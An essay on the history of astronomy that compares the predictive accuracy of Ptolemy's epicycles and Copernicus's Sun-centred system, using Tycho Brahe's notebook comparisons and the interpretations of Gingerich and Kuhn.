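# Epicycles, Heliocentrism and Predictive Success: Can a Theory's Accuracy Outweigh Its Explanatory Correctness?

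## How did Ptolemy's epicycles predict where a planet would appear?

A scientific model has predictive accuracy if its forecasts come close to what people later observe, and explanatory correctness if it describes the real arrangement and causes behind the observations. The two usually go together, and planetary astronomy is the best-known case in which they did not. For about fourteen centuries, astronomers forecast the positions of the planets from a theory that placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. The first detailed theory to put the Sun there instead was nearer the truth but did not clearly forecast better. Judging how far a model's accuracy can make up for its being wrong about the world requires first understanding what the old theory did and why it worked as well as it did.

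### What there was to predict

An astronomer without a telescope can see a planet's direction but not its distance. Apart from the daily turning of the whole sky, a planet appears as a point of light that moves slowly against the stars from night to night. The Sun also moves against the stars, completing a circle called the ecliptic once a year, and the planets stay within several degrees of that circle. Two angles therefore specify a planet's position in the sky. Longitude is its position along the ecliptic, measured eastwards from the point where the Sun stands at the spring equinox. Latitude is its angular distance above or below the ecliptic. Astronomers give both in degrees and arcminutes (60′ to the degree); the full Moon is about 30′ across.

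Longitude is the harder of the two to forecast because no planet moves steadily. Mars circles the sky in 687 days on average, Jupiter in a little under 12 years and Saturn in about 29 and a half, usually drifting east. From time to time, though, each slows, stops, moves west for weeks or months, then stops and turns east again, which is called retrograde motion. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 5* (2024) reports that Mars's retrograde motion typically lasts a couple of months and recurs a little over two years apart. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backwards around opposition, when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Mercury and Venus never reach opposition. They swing from one side of the Sun to the other, at most about 29° and 47° away from it, and move backwards as they cross from the evening sky to the morning sky.

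Astronomers proposed three competing arrangements of the heavens to account for all this. Ptolemy, in *The Almagest*, written at Alexandria around AD 150, put the Earth at rest in the centre, with the Moon, the Sun and the planets going round it. In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet that spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe kept the Earth at rest with the Moon and Sun going round it, but had the planets go round the Sun. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) points out that the Greeks had already considered some mixed schemes of this last kind.

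### A circle on a circle

Ptolemy's model of Mars begins with a large circle round the Earth, the deferent. A point, C, travels eastwards along the deferent once every 687 days. C is the centre of a smaller circle, the epicycle, and Mars moves round the epicycle, also eastwards. The Greek geometer Apollonius had worked with such pairs of circles some 350 years earlier and knew that they can make a planet go backwards. On the outer side of the epicycle, the planet's motion round the epicycle adds to the motion of C, so the planet moves quickly eastwards. On the inner side, the two motions oppose each other. If the motion round the epicycle is faster there, an observer on the Earth sees the planet move west until it has passed that part of the epicycle.

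Ptolemy's method needs two rates of motion and the ratio of the two circles' sizes. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (Scholz, 2022) gives the rates for Mars as 0.524° a day for the epicycle's center, C, and 0.462° a day for the planet on its epicycle, measured from the line from the Earth through C. The two rates add up to 0.986°, the Sun's average daily motion, as do the rates for Jupiter and Saturn. The lecture notes in Florida State University's *Ancient Astronomy* give the counts behind this relation. Mars makes 42 circuits and 37 backward runs in 79 years, Jupiter makes 6 and 65 in 71 years, and Saturn makes 2 and 57 in 59 years. For each planet, the two counts add up to the number of years.

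Expressed geometrically, the sum becomes a rule that Ptolemy proved for the three outer planets. The radius from C to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves at the real Sun's average speed. So when Mars is opposite the mean Sun, it is at the point on its epicycle nearest the Earth and in the middle of its backward motion. For Mercury and Venus, C itself lies in the direction of the mean Sun and goes round with it once a year, while the planet circles C and so swings to either side of the Sun. Ptolemy gave no reason why the motion of every planet should be tied to the Sun.

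### The same thing with the Earth in motion

The reason is that every epicycle model contains the Earth's own yearly journey. To see this, draw an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and another from the Sun to Mars. Added together, they make the arrow from the Earth to Mars, whose direction is all that an observer sees:

Earth→Mars = Sun→Mars + Earth→Sun

The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows, Earth→Sun and Sun→Mars, which can be added in either order. If Sun→Mars is drawn first, starting at the Earth, its tip traces a circle around the Earth every 687 days. This circle is the deferent, and it is as large as Mars's orbit. If Earth→Sun is then drawn from that tip, it traces a second circle around the tip every year. This is the epicycle, and it is as large as the Earth's orbit. Its radius is parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun because it is the same line, moved.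 So the deferent of an outer planet is the planet's real path round the Sun, centred on the Earth instead, and the epicycle is the Earth's path with each arrow reversed, since the arrow runs from Earth to Sun.

For Venus, the sum is Earth→Sun + Sun→Venus. The Greeks always took the larger circle as the deferent, so the circles swap roles compared with the outer planets. Venus's deferent is the Sun's apparent yearly circle around the Earth, which is the Earth's own motion in reverse, and its epicycle is its real orbit around the Sun.

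Scholz's proof also shows that multiplying both arrows by the same number does not change the direction of their sum. Positions in the sky therefore determine the ratio of the two circles' sizes but not their absolute sizes. Ptolemy had only angles, so he gave every deferent a radius of 60 units and worked out each epicycle to match. He wrote fractions in sixtieths, so 39;30 means 39 and 30/60, or 39.5. In the table, the modern radii are from Florida State University and the implied distances are from Rushkin.

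| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Epicycle from modern orbits | Distance from the Sun implied by Ptolemy (Earth = 1) | Modern distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22;30 | 23;14 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43;10 | 43;24 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 39;30 | 39;22 | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| Jupiter | 11;30 | 11;32 | 5.217 | 5.204 |
| Saturn | 6;30 | 6;17 | 9.231 | 9.582 |

Ptolemy's numbers give a decent scale model of the solar system if they are read with the Sun in the middle. Mars's distance from the Sun is right to within a third of one per cent, and Saturn's, the least accurate, is about 4% too small. Ptolemy did not read the numbers that way, and his forecasts did not require him to. If the planets moved on perfect circles round the Sun at steady speeds, astronomers would forecast the same longitudes whether they assumed a still Earth or a moving one, and no record of positions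 could show which assumption was right.

Scholz goes further and argues that the Greeks may have reached epicycles by this route. Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, and the first documented work on epicycles, by Apollonius, came at most a generation later. No surviving text connects epicycles to Aristarchus's system, and most historians treat the timing as coincidence.

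### Mars at opposition, computed twice

If Mars moves steadily on circles, its apparent backward speed at opposition depends on how far it moves sideways in a day and its distance from Earth.

In the epicycle model, the Earth is at rest, and Mars lies at the inner edge of its epicycle, 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units from the Earth. The epicycle's center, C, moves forward at 60 × 0.524 = 31.4. (These speeds are in units of length times degrees per day, so dividing by a distance gives degrees per day.) The radius from C to Mars turns at 0.524 + 0.462 = 0.986° a day against the stars. Because Mars is on the inner side, this carries it backward at 39.5 × 0.986 = 38.9. The net motion is 7.5 backward, and 7.5 ÷ 20.5 gives 0.37° a day to the west as seen from the Earth.

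For a model with a moving Earth, *The retrograde motion of Mars, as seen from Earth, and Ptolemy's epicycles* (College of the Holy Cross, 2010) gives the Earth an orbital radius of 92.9 million miles and a period of 365 days, and Mars a radius of 141.5 million miles and a period of 686.8 days. Both planets move in the same direction, with the Earth on the inside. Multiplying each radius by the degrees the planet covers in a day gives 92.9 × 0.986 = 91.6 for the Earth and 141.5 × 0.524 = 74.2 for Mars, a difference of 17.4. When the Earth passes Mars, the two are 141.5 − 92.9 = 48.6 million miles apart. Dividing 17.4 by 48.6 shows that Mars seems to move west by 0.36° a day, about two thirds of the Moon's width.

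The remaining difference of a hundredth of a degree comes from the sizes of the circles, whose ratio is 1.523 for the modern orbits and 1.519 for Ptolemy's. If his epicycle is reduced from 39.5 to 39.4, the first calculation also gives 0.36, because it is then the second calculation with every length multiplied by the same factor.

The length of the whole backward run follows from the same sum of arrows. In PIMS's *Mars for Simpletons* (1999), a note from a Canadian mathematics institute, the position of Mars minus the position of the Earth takes a single line, and Mars is retrograde whenever its velocity points to the wrong side of the line of sight. Let R be the size of Mars's orbit and ω its angular speed, both with the Earth's value as 1, and let φ be the angle between the two planets as seen from the Sun. The condition then works out as

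cos φ > (1 + ωR²) / (R(1 + ω))

With R = 1.523 and ω = 0.531, the right-hand side is 0.957, so Mars moves backwards while φ is less than 16.8°. The Earth gains 0.462° a day on Mars, so it takes about 73 days to go from 16.8° behind to 16.8° ahead. In that time Mars moves back about 16° in longitude. The backward motion begins again 779 days after it last began. The two-circle model therefore agrees with observers' reports that the backward motion lasts a couple of months and recurs every two years and a bit.

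### Unequal loops and the equant

In a model of this kind, every backward run of Mars covers 16° and lasts 73 days, wherever in the zodiac it falls, but the real runs vary. Mars also takes longer to cross one half of the zodiac than the other, even apart from the effect of its backward runs. Hipparchus, the leading Greek astronomer of the second century BC, had shown that none of the planetary theories of his day agreed with the observations, but he did not solve the problem. Ptolemy described the difficulty as two irregularities in one motion, one linked to the Sun and the other to the planet's place in the zodiac, so mixed that it is hard to tell which effects come from which.

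The epicycle accounts for the irregularity that goes with the Sun. The obvious remedy for the other irregularity was to move the centre of the deferent away from the Earth, an arrangement called an eccentric. C then appears to move slowly on the far side of the circle and quickly on the near side, though its speed about the centre is constant. Hipparchus had modelled the Sun's motion this way, with an offset of 1/24 of the radius, and his theory remained in use into the seventeenth century.

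For Mars, two kinds of evidence required different offsets of the deferent's centre from the Earth. Changes in the planet's speed round the zodiac required an offset of about 12 units on a deferent of radius 60, while changes in the size of its loops, which show how near the epicycle comes, required half as much. Ptolemy reported that one figure was very nearly double the other for all three outer planets, and he built this discrepancy into the model. For Mars, he put the deferent's centre 6 units from the Earth, which gave the right distances, and put a second point, later called the equant, 6 units further along the same line. The epicycle's centre, C, moved at a constant angular speed as seen from the equant. It therefore covered less ground in a day on the side of the circle farthest from the Earth, where it was close to the equant, than on the near side.

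The equant improves the prediction of how fast Mars moves backward at opposition. With a deferent shifted by 12 units and no equant, Mars moves backward by 0.88° a day at its nearest opposition to the Earth and 0.23° a day at its farthest. With the equant, the figures are 0.30° and 0.40°, close to the modern elliptical orbit's figures of about 0.28° and 0.39°. Without the equant, the predicted speed is about three times too high at the nearest opposition, and the order is reversed, since the real Mars moves backward more slowly when it is near.

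Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, used the retrograde arcs of Mars to show that the model needs both the displaced circle and the equant. He suggested that Ptolemy probably discovered the equant this way, though Ptolemy left no account of the discovery. According to Scholz, an epicycle on a displaced circle without an equant can misplace Mars by about 10°. *From Eudoxus to Einstein* puts the error with an equant at less than 10′, about sixty times smaller, but this assumes good parameters, and the tables in use were less accurate. The distances from Earth to equant were 12 for Mars, 5;30 for Jupiter, 6;50 for Saturn and 2;30 for Venus.

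### From three oppositions to any date

Ptolemy got these numbers from a handful of dated sightings. For Mars he began with three oppositions spread over about eight and a half years. At opposition the Earth, the planet and C lie in one line, so the epicycle has no effect on the planet's direction and the other irregularity can be measured alone. Between the first and second oppositions, C would have advanced by 81°44′ at its average rate, but Mars advanced by 67°50′. Between the second and third, the figures were 95°28′ and 93°44′. Ptolemy searched for the size and direction of the offset that would turn the average angles into the observed ones. He first treated C as moving on a circle centred on the equant, then corrected for the displaced deferent and repeated the calculation. One more sighting, away from opposition, was enough to determine an epicycle's size. For Jupiter he used a measurement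 made before sunrise, when the planet was at the same longitude as the Moon, and got 11;30.

After that, forecasting was routine. For example, on some date the average motions might put C 90° past the far point of the deferent, as seen from the equant, and Mars 90° around its epicycle.

1. C is level with the equant, so it lies 12 units from the Earth along the axis through the three centres and √(60² − 6²) = 59.7 units to the side of it. From the Earth, C appears 78.6° past the far point and not 90°.
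2. The radius from C to Mars points at 90° + 90° = 180°, back along the axis. Laying off 39.5 units in that direction puts Mars 27.5 units behind the Earth along the axis, still 59.7 units to the side.
3. From the Earth, that is 114.7° past the far point. Add the longitude of the far point, and the result is the longitude of Mars.

Without the offsets, the answer would have been 123.4°, almost 9° away. Ptolemy did these calculations with a table of chords, the ancient equivalent of sines, and tabulated the corrections so that others didn't have to repeat the geometry. He used one epicycle per planet. The popular story that astronomers kept adding circles raises the separate question of what extra circles can achieve.

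### Where the model failed on its own terms

Ptolemy had said he would derive every irregularity in the heavens from "regular and circular motions", because only these suited divine things. He departed from this principle with the equant, choosing accurate prediction where the two conflicted. C, the epicycle's centre, moves on a circle, but its motion is uniform about a point other than the circle's centre. Later astronomers, including Copernicus, objected to this. Ptolemy seems to have anticipated the objection. Before presenting the planetary theories, he warned that he might have to assume things with no immediate basis in the observations, and he defended these assumptions by saying that they agreed with what people saw.

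Mercury is hard to see, and some of Ptolemy's sightings of it were poor. They led him to conclude, wrongly, that Mercury's epicycle comes closest to the Earth twice in each circuit. To reproduce this effect, he made the centre of Mercury's deferent move around a small circle.

The Moon was a worse problem because anyone could check the predictions. Hipparchus's lunar theory worked at new and full Moon but went wrong in between. Ptolemy corrected the longitudes by adding a kind of crank that pulls the Moon's epicycle towards the Earth at each half Moon, so that the epicycle looks larger and shifts the Moon further. But this also brings the Moon itself closer. Its distance in the model ranges from about 64 Earth radii down to 34, a ratio of 1.9, so the half Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide as the full Moon. According to *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, the real change in width is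 14%.

Ptolemy did not excuse this by treating the circles as mere devices for calculation. In a later work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, he described them as real mechanisms nested one inside the next, and used them to calculate the size of the universe. He placed the Sun 1,210 Earth radii away, about one-nineteenth of the true distance.

Predicting a planet's latitude, its angle north or south of the ecliptic, was a separate problem. Each planet's orbit is tilted slightly against the Earth's, and the tilted planes all pass through the Sun, but Ptolemy's had to pass through or near the Earth. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn he tilted the deferent against the ecliptic and then the epicycle against the deferent, so he had to find two angles for each planet. An outer planet's epicycle corresponds to the Earth's own orbit, so it should be parallel to the ecliptic, but he had no way of knowing that.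 For Mercury and Venus he made the deferent rock up and down as the planet went round. He gave a simpler and better version of the scheme in the *Planetary Hypotheses*.

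## Did Copernicus's Sun-centred system predict better?

Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* (1543) offered a full alternative to Ptolemy's theory, with numbers for every planet. It explained the planets' apparent backward motion by the Earth's yearly orbit, which eliminated the large epicycle that had carried each planet. That change alone does not alter any prediction, because both theories find a planet's direction by adding the same two vectors, and the order of addition does not matter. Any gain in accuracy had to come from the theory's account of each planet's uneven speed around the zodiac or from its parameters, the numbers astronomers set from observations.

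### A small circle in place of the equant

Copernicus objected to Ptolemy's equant, the off-centre point about which the motion looks steady, and looked for a combination of uniform circular motions that would have the same effect. With Ptolemy's figures for Mars (a circle of radius 60, with its centre offset by 6 and the equant by 12), his solution is as follows.

1. Draw a circle of radius 60 with its centre 9 units from the centre of the Earth's orbit, which plays the part of the mean Sun.
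2. Let a point travel steadily round this circle once in 687 days.
3. Put Mars on a small circle of radius 3 centred on that point. The small radius points inwards when the travelling point is farthest from the Sun, and it turns steadily at twice the rate of the large one.

At the far end of the orbit, Mars is 60 + 9 − 3 = 66 units from the mean Sun, and at the near end 60 − 9 + 3 = 54. Ptolemy's offset of 6 gives the same two distances. When the large radius has turned through 90°, Mars is 12 units along the axis and 60 to the side, compared with 12 and 59.7 in Ptolemy's construction. For any planet, Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's offsets of e and 2e with an offset of 1.5e and a small circle of radius 0.5e.

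The match holds all the way round the orbit. When the large radius has turned through an angle α from the far end, Mars lies exactly in the direction α from Ptolemy's equant point, at a distance of 60 − 6 cos α. Seen from that point, Mars therefore still moves at a steady angular rate. Copernicus removed the equant but kept its effect. The two constructions differ only in Mars's distance from the point, and never by more than 0.3 units. The resulting directions differ by at most about 3′ as seen from the Sun, and by less than half a degree as seen from the Earth, which comes much closer to Mars.

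According to the historian Gingerich, in *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus*, the astronomer Ibn ash-Shatir of Damascus had proposed an equivalent device two centuries earlier, with two small circles on a centred one. Copernicus used that version in his first sketch of the theory, written before 1514, but nobody has settled whether he knew of Ibn ash-Shatir's work. Copernicus's system was no simpler to compute with, since it needed 18 circles for longitudes and Ptolemy's needed 15.

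### Fresh numbers for an old clock

Copernicus had little data for setting his parameters. Ptolemy's *Almagest* gave him a few score ancient sightings, about the minimum the theory required. He had no method for weighing many imperfect observations against one another, so he treated the old ones as exact. He used his own sightings to make only slight changes to Ptolemy's offsets and the directions of the far points, and to reset the planets' average longitudes. Gingerich compares this to resetting the hands of a clock whose mechanism is still faulty.

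On leaves bound into his copy of the Alfonsine Tables, Copernicus wrote that Mars was more than 2° ahead of its predicted position and Saturn 1.5° behind. The note has no date, but Gingerich found that only February and March 1504 fit that pair of errors. Copernicus never gave such errors as a reason for proposing that the Earth moves. According to Gingerich, this was because he knew that new parameters in the old Earth-centred system would remove them.

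### From theory to almanac

Astronomers predicted where Mars would be on a given date from tables derived from Ptolemy's or Copernicus's geometry, rather than from the geometry itself. The tables listed each planet's average motion and the corrections to apply at each stage of its circuit. They were then used to calculate an ephemeris, a list of positions by date. Making the tables and calculating the ephemeris both introduced errors that were not in the theory.

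Astronomers in Toledo compiled the Alfonsine Tables under King Alfonso X of Castile. The tables start from 1252 and were first printed in 1483. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, recomputed them and found that they follow Ptolemy's model, with one epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of his original parameters. The only substantial addition concerned the slow drift of the stars. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries, which agreed closely with the published almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the leading ephemeris-maker of the early sixteenth century.

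Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, published the Prutenic Tables in 1551 from the numbers in *De revolutionibus*. Like all such tables, they list positions as seen from the Earth, so users needed no opinion on whether the Earth moves. Reinhold praised Copernicus in the introduction without mentioning the Sun-centred arrangement. On the title page of his own copy of *De revolutionibus* he wrote that celestial motion is uniform and circular or made up of uniform and circular parts, so he evidently admired Copernicus's small circles. The new tables quickly displaced the old ones, although nobody had yet made the regular observations that could show which were better.

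### The same worst errors before and after

By the 1960s, Bryant Tuckerman of IBM had calculated the planets' actual positions over some sixteen centuries, and Gingerich used them to plot the errors in the old ephemerides. He took the Alfonsine predictions from Stoeffler, whose ephemerides ran to 1551, and the Copernican ones from several compilers, beginning with Johannes Stadius. Stadius, whose tables start in 1554, was the first to base a major ephemeris on Copernicus's parameters.

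The pattern of errors in an ephemeris shows which tables the astronomer used, but the largest errors are about the same size in both traditions. In the older ephemerides, the longitude of Mars is sometimes wrong by as much as 5°, or ten times the width of the full Moon. In 1625 the Copernican error for Mars was also nearly 5°, and Kepler complained about it in print. Gingerich found little difference in the average errors either, and concluded that if bad predictions had amounted to a crisis in astronomy before Copernicus, there was nearly as much of a crisis after him.

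These curves measure how large a forecast's error could be, but an astronomer choosing between two sets of tables would have wanted to know which was likely to be more accurate on a given night.

### Tycho's notebooks

Tycho Brahe kept the only extensive sixteenth-century record that bears on whether Copernicus's system predicted better. According to MacTutor, a biographical archive, he obtained Stadius's *Ephemerides* at thirteen, immediately after a predicted solar eclipse in August 1560. When Jupiter and Saturn passed each other in the sky three years later, the almanacs had the wrong day, including those based on Copernicus. Tycho later recalled that the event had agreed with neither the Ptolemaic nor the Copernican theory, though rather better with the Copernican.

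On 1 May 1564, aged seventeen, Tycho Brahe recorded the observed longitudes of four planets alongside the predictions of two ephemerides, one Alfonsine and one Copernican. The Alfonsine predictions were closer for Venus and Saturn, and the Copernican ones were closer for Mars and Jupiter. Seven of the eight predictions were off by more than 50′. He continued making such comparisons until 1601, eventually with instruments that could measure positions to within a few arcminutes, far less than the errors he was measuring.

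An essay in the science review Inference collects every comparison in the notebooks. It treats forecasts from the Alfonsine Tables as Ptolemy's and those from the Prutenic Tables or *De revolutionibus* as Copernicus's. Of the 301 longitude comparisons, Copernicus was closer in 172 and Ptolemy in 122, with 7 ties. The counts in the table come from the essay, and the median errors were calculated from its dated entries, ignoring whether a forecast was ahead or behind.

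| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties | Median error, Ptolemy | Median error, Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 | 9′ | 17′ |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 32′ | 31′ |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 | 1°1′ | 29′ |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 38′ | 39′ |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 | 3°0′ | 53′ |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 | 1°1′ | 18′ |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 | 1°16′ | 11′ |

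The Copernican forecasts were typically three to seven times more accurate than the old tables for the three outer planets, about as accurate for Venus and the Moon, and less accurate for the Sun. Cyprian von Leowitz, an astronomer whom Tycho visited in 1569, had already told him much the same from experience, saying that Copernicus was better for the outer planets and Ptolemy for Mercury and Venus.

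For latitude, however, Ptolemy was closer in 118 of 198 comparisons and Copernicus in 76, with 4 ties. For Saturn in December 1591, the Alfonsine latitudes were within about 6′ of what Tycho saw, while the Copernican ones were off by almost a degree. In the same weeks, the Copernican longitudes were right to within 10′ and the Alfonsine ones were wrong by nearly 3°. A Sun-centred theory ought to have had an advantage in latitude, since the tilted planes of the real orbits pass through the Sun, but Copernicus did not exploit this and used one arrangement of circles for longitude and an entirely different one for latitude.

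Tycho also timed lunar eclipses. In September 1578 the Copernican forecast was 5 to 10 minutes late and the Alfonsine one 45 to 70 minutes late. In 1580 and January 1581 the Copernican forecasts were about half an hour early, or slightly more, and the Alfonsine ones about an hour late. The errors were closer in August 1581, at 21 minutes for the Copernican forecast and roughly half an hour for the Alfonsine. In November 1584 Tycho's figure from the Copernican Prutenic Tables was 2 minutes out, and the Alfonsine one was more than an hour out. But the time he recorded from Michael Maestlin's 1571 edition of the Prutenic Tables was over an hour and a half late, worse than the Alfonsine. Two Copernican computations of the same eclipse could therefore differ by more than a Copernican and an Alfonsine one did.

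### How much the counts can carry

The 301 comparisons behind the tally of 172 to 122 are not independent. Tycho tended to observe a planet on many nights in one season, and errors in the tables change slowly, so comparisons from neighbouring nights give nearly the same result. Of the 59 Mars comparisons, sixteen date from 1591 and fifteen from 1593. Of the 46 for Saturn, fifteen fall between February and April 1600, and the Ptolemaic prediction was closer in all fifteen.

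One way to allow for this is to count each year once per planet, in favour of whichever tables were closer more often that year. Copernicus then wins 13 of 15 years for Mars, 11 of 16 for Jupiter and 11 of 13 for Saturn. Ptolemy wins 6 of 7 years for the Sun and ties the other. Copernicus's advantage for the outer planets therefore remains, but it rests on far fewer cases. Even the years are not fully independent, because Saturn takes nearly three decades to orbit the Sun and an error in its tables can last for ten years or more.

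The size of the margins also matters. When Ptolemy was closer for Saturn, the median margin was 3′, close to the limit of what Tycho could measure. When Copernicus was closer, it was about 2°. Ptolemy's fifteen wins in 1600 come from a season when both sets of tables were wrong by 30′ to 45′ and the older set happened to be wrong by 2′ to 5′ less. A count gives each of these nights the same weight as a night in 1591 when the Copernican figure was better by 2°50′.

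For Mars, the comparison depends heavily on the season. From late April to mid-June 1591, the Alfonsine forecasts were between 2.5° and more than 4° ahead of the planet, while the Copernican ones stayed within about 22′ of it. In August 1593, when Mars came to opposition unusually near the Earth, the Alfonsine forecasts were about 5° ahead and the Copernican ones about 4.5° behind, errors of nine or ten times the Moon's apparent width. The Copernican forecasts were still closer on most of those nights, on some by less than half a degree. Tycho's notebooks are compatible with Gingerich's curves in that the worst errors of the two sets were about equally bad, and on many other nights the newer tables were much closer. The average error over all dates can't be determined from the notebooks, because Tycho chose when to observe and more than half of the Mars comparisons come from two seasons.

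### Did the central Sun do it?

Of the 301 comparisons, 91 concern the Sun and the Moon and cannot test which body is at the centre. The Moon goes round the Earth in both systems, and the Sun's apparent path is the same circle whether the Sun or the Earth moves. Eclipse timings cannot test it either, for the same reason. Of the remaining 210 comparisons, all planetary, Copernicus was more accurate in 147 and Ptolemy in 60, with 3 ties.

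Even these comparisons are between tables that differed in age as well as in arrangement. The Alfonsine Tables were three centuries old in Tycho's day and rested on parameters that were mostly Ptolemy's. Small errors in a planet's average speed build up over time. An error of 0.02 of an arcsecond a day (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute) adds up to less than 4′ over thirty years of observation, but to 36′ after three hundred. Copernicus had reset the average longitudes in his own lifetime. If astronomers had kept Ptolemy's circles and reset the average longitudes at the same date, they would have removed at least that part of the older system's disadvantage.

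The geometry also implies that Mars's median error of 3° in the old tables must come mainly from the parameters. Placing the Sun at the centre changes no longitude, and replacing the equant with the small circle changes Mars's by less than half a degree, which is far too little to explain the error.

Circles had not reached the limit of their accuracy either. In *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, Gearhart (1985) concluded that fairly simple extensions of compound-circle models would have fit Tycho's observations in both longitude and latitude. One extension was to measure the orbits from the true Sun rather than the mean Sun, and others added an epicycle or two. All were within the mathematics of the time. The errors that remained until Kepler came from the particular models and numbers in use. Tycho's own system could reproduce any Copernican forecast with the Earth at rest, so more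 accurate predicted positions could not by themselves have shown that the Earth moves.

The essay in Inference draws a stronger conclusion from the same record: astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory and needed no other. The evidence supports only the claim that they had a good reason to adopt the Copernican tables, which Reinhold made without endorsing the theory. Tycho, who had the best data of anyone, adopted the Copernican arrangement of the planets round the Sun but denied that the Earth, "that hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion", went round it too. His notebooks were still unpublished when he died in 1601, so few of his contemporaries could have counted how often the Copernican tables were more accurate.

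### Kuhn's two verdicts

In *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that the Prutenic Tables were for most purposes "measurably superior to the old", but that Copernicus's mathematical system was "intrinsically no more accurate than Ptolemy's". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that Ptolemy's predictions for the planets had been as good as Copernicus's, and that the new theory "scarcely improved upon" them until Kepler.

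The second verdict became the usual one. Crupi (2023), *The case of early Copernicanism*, traces the wider view behind it, that the observations did not favour Copernicus before Kepler, from the physicist Pierre Duhem in 1908 to writers of the past few years. Crupi disputes that view because of what the Sun-centred theory could explain, but largely accepts it on accuracy. Crupi (2025) does not deny that complete models of either kind, with all their parameters filled in, were empirically indistinguishable around 1600 "in a relevant sense". That is right about what the two kinds of model could be made to predict, but the tables astronomers had at the time did differ, by almost 3° for Saturn's position in December 1591.

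Kuhn's earlier judgement fits the numbers better than his later one because it treats the tables and the system separately. The Copernican tables gave better longitudes for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, often by a degree or more, and this advantage remains after every allowance for clustered dates. The tables were not better for latitudes, the Sun or Venus, and little or none of their advantage came from putting the Sun in the middle. Kuhn's later verdict does fit the worst errors for Mars, but Gingerich, who broadly shared that verdict, noted that Tycho's own comparisons usually favoured Copernicus. Some economists repeat a stronger claim, that the Ptolemaic system at first predicted planetary positions better. This is true for latitude but false for the longitudes of four of the five planets.

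## What did the Sun-centred system explain that Ptolemy's did not?

Accurate tables could not show whether the Earth moves, so Copernicus's better argument was that his system explained certain features of the planets' motions that Ptolemy had described correctly but could not explain.

### Five lines that keep step with the Sun

Leaving aside the offsets, Ptolemy's theory of longitude uses eleven turning lines, one for the Sun and two for each of the five planets. A planet's first line runs from the Earth to the centre of its epicycle, and its second runs from that centre to the planet. Ptolemy had to find the speed and starting direction of each line from observation, yet five of them, one for each planet, always point in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the mean Sun.

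*Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* (Unruh, 2008) describes this agreement as a great puzzle that Copernicus solved. Copernicus's system has six lines from the Sun, one to the Earth and one to each of the five planets. The five extra lines in Ptolemy's system are all copies of the Earth's line.

In the Sun-centred system, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn appear to move backwards at opposition because that is when the Earth, on a smaller and faster orbit, overtakes them. Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun in the sky because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Venus appears farthest from the Sun when the line of sight from the Earth just touches its orbit. Its orbit is 0.72 times the size of the Earth's, so the greatest angle between Venus and the Sun is 46°, since sin 46° = 0.72.

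Ptolemy's theory also reproduces both facts, but only because he chose speeds that do so. Rhodes Mill's *Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale*, an animated diagram, raises the question of why the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn could not have different periods if the Earth is the centre. If Mars's epicycle turned slightly faster, Mars would move backwards at opposition in some years and when it appears near the Sun in others. If C for Venus drifted away from the Sun, Venus would eventually shine at midnight. Ptolemy's circles could have described either of these skies, but neither could occur if the planets and the Earth orbit the Sun.

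An orbiting Earth also links the size of the backward runs to how often they occur. Copernicus pointed out in *De Revolutionibus Orbium Cœlestium, Libri VI* that they become smaller and more frequent from Mars to Jupiter to Saturn. Applying the condition for backward motion used earlier for Mars to circular orbits of the modern sizes gives runs of about 16° for Mars, 10° for Jupiter and 7° for Saturn, recurring every 779, 399 and 378 days. A more distant planet moves more slowly, so the Earth catches up with it sooner, and the planet's apparent direction changes less as the Earth moves from side to side.

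### One scale for all the planets

Ptolemy could have doubled both of Mars's circles, or halved both of Saturn's, without changing any of his predictions. Copernicus's system does not allow this, because one of each planet's two circles is the Earth's orbit, which must be the same size for every planet. Dividing the radius of the planet's other circle by the radius of the Earth's orbit gives the planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. The Copernican and modern distances in the table come from Macmillan's *Average Distances of the Planets from the Sun*.

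| Planet | From Ptolemy's circles | Copernicus | Modern | Time to circle the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 ÷ 60 = 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 88 days |
| Venus | 43.17 ÷ 60 = 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 225 days |
| Earth | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 365 days |
| Mars | 60 ÷ 39.5 = 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 687 days |
| Jupiter | 60 ÷ 11.5 = 5.22 | 5.22 | 5.20 | 11.9 years |
| Saturn | 60 ÷ 6.5 = 9.23 | 9.07 | 9.55 | 29.5 years |

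Copernicus's distances are no more accurate than the ones implied by Ptolemy's circles, and his figure for Saturn is slightly worse. He contributed the rule that combines five separate ratios, one for each planet, into a single map of distances from the Sun. On that map, the farther a planet is from the Sun, the longer it takes to go round, and the Earth, which lies between Venus and Mars, has a period between theirs.

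Without the rule, astronomers had to order the planets by other means, and they disagreed. Plato's followers put Mercury and Venus beyond the Sun, Ptolemy put both on the near side, and the twelfth-century astronomer al-Bitruji put one on each side.

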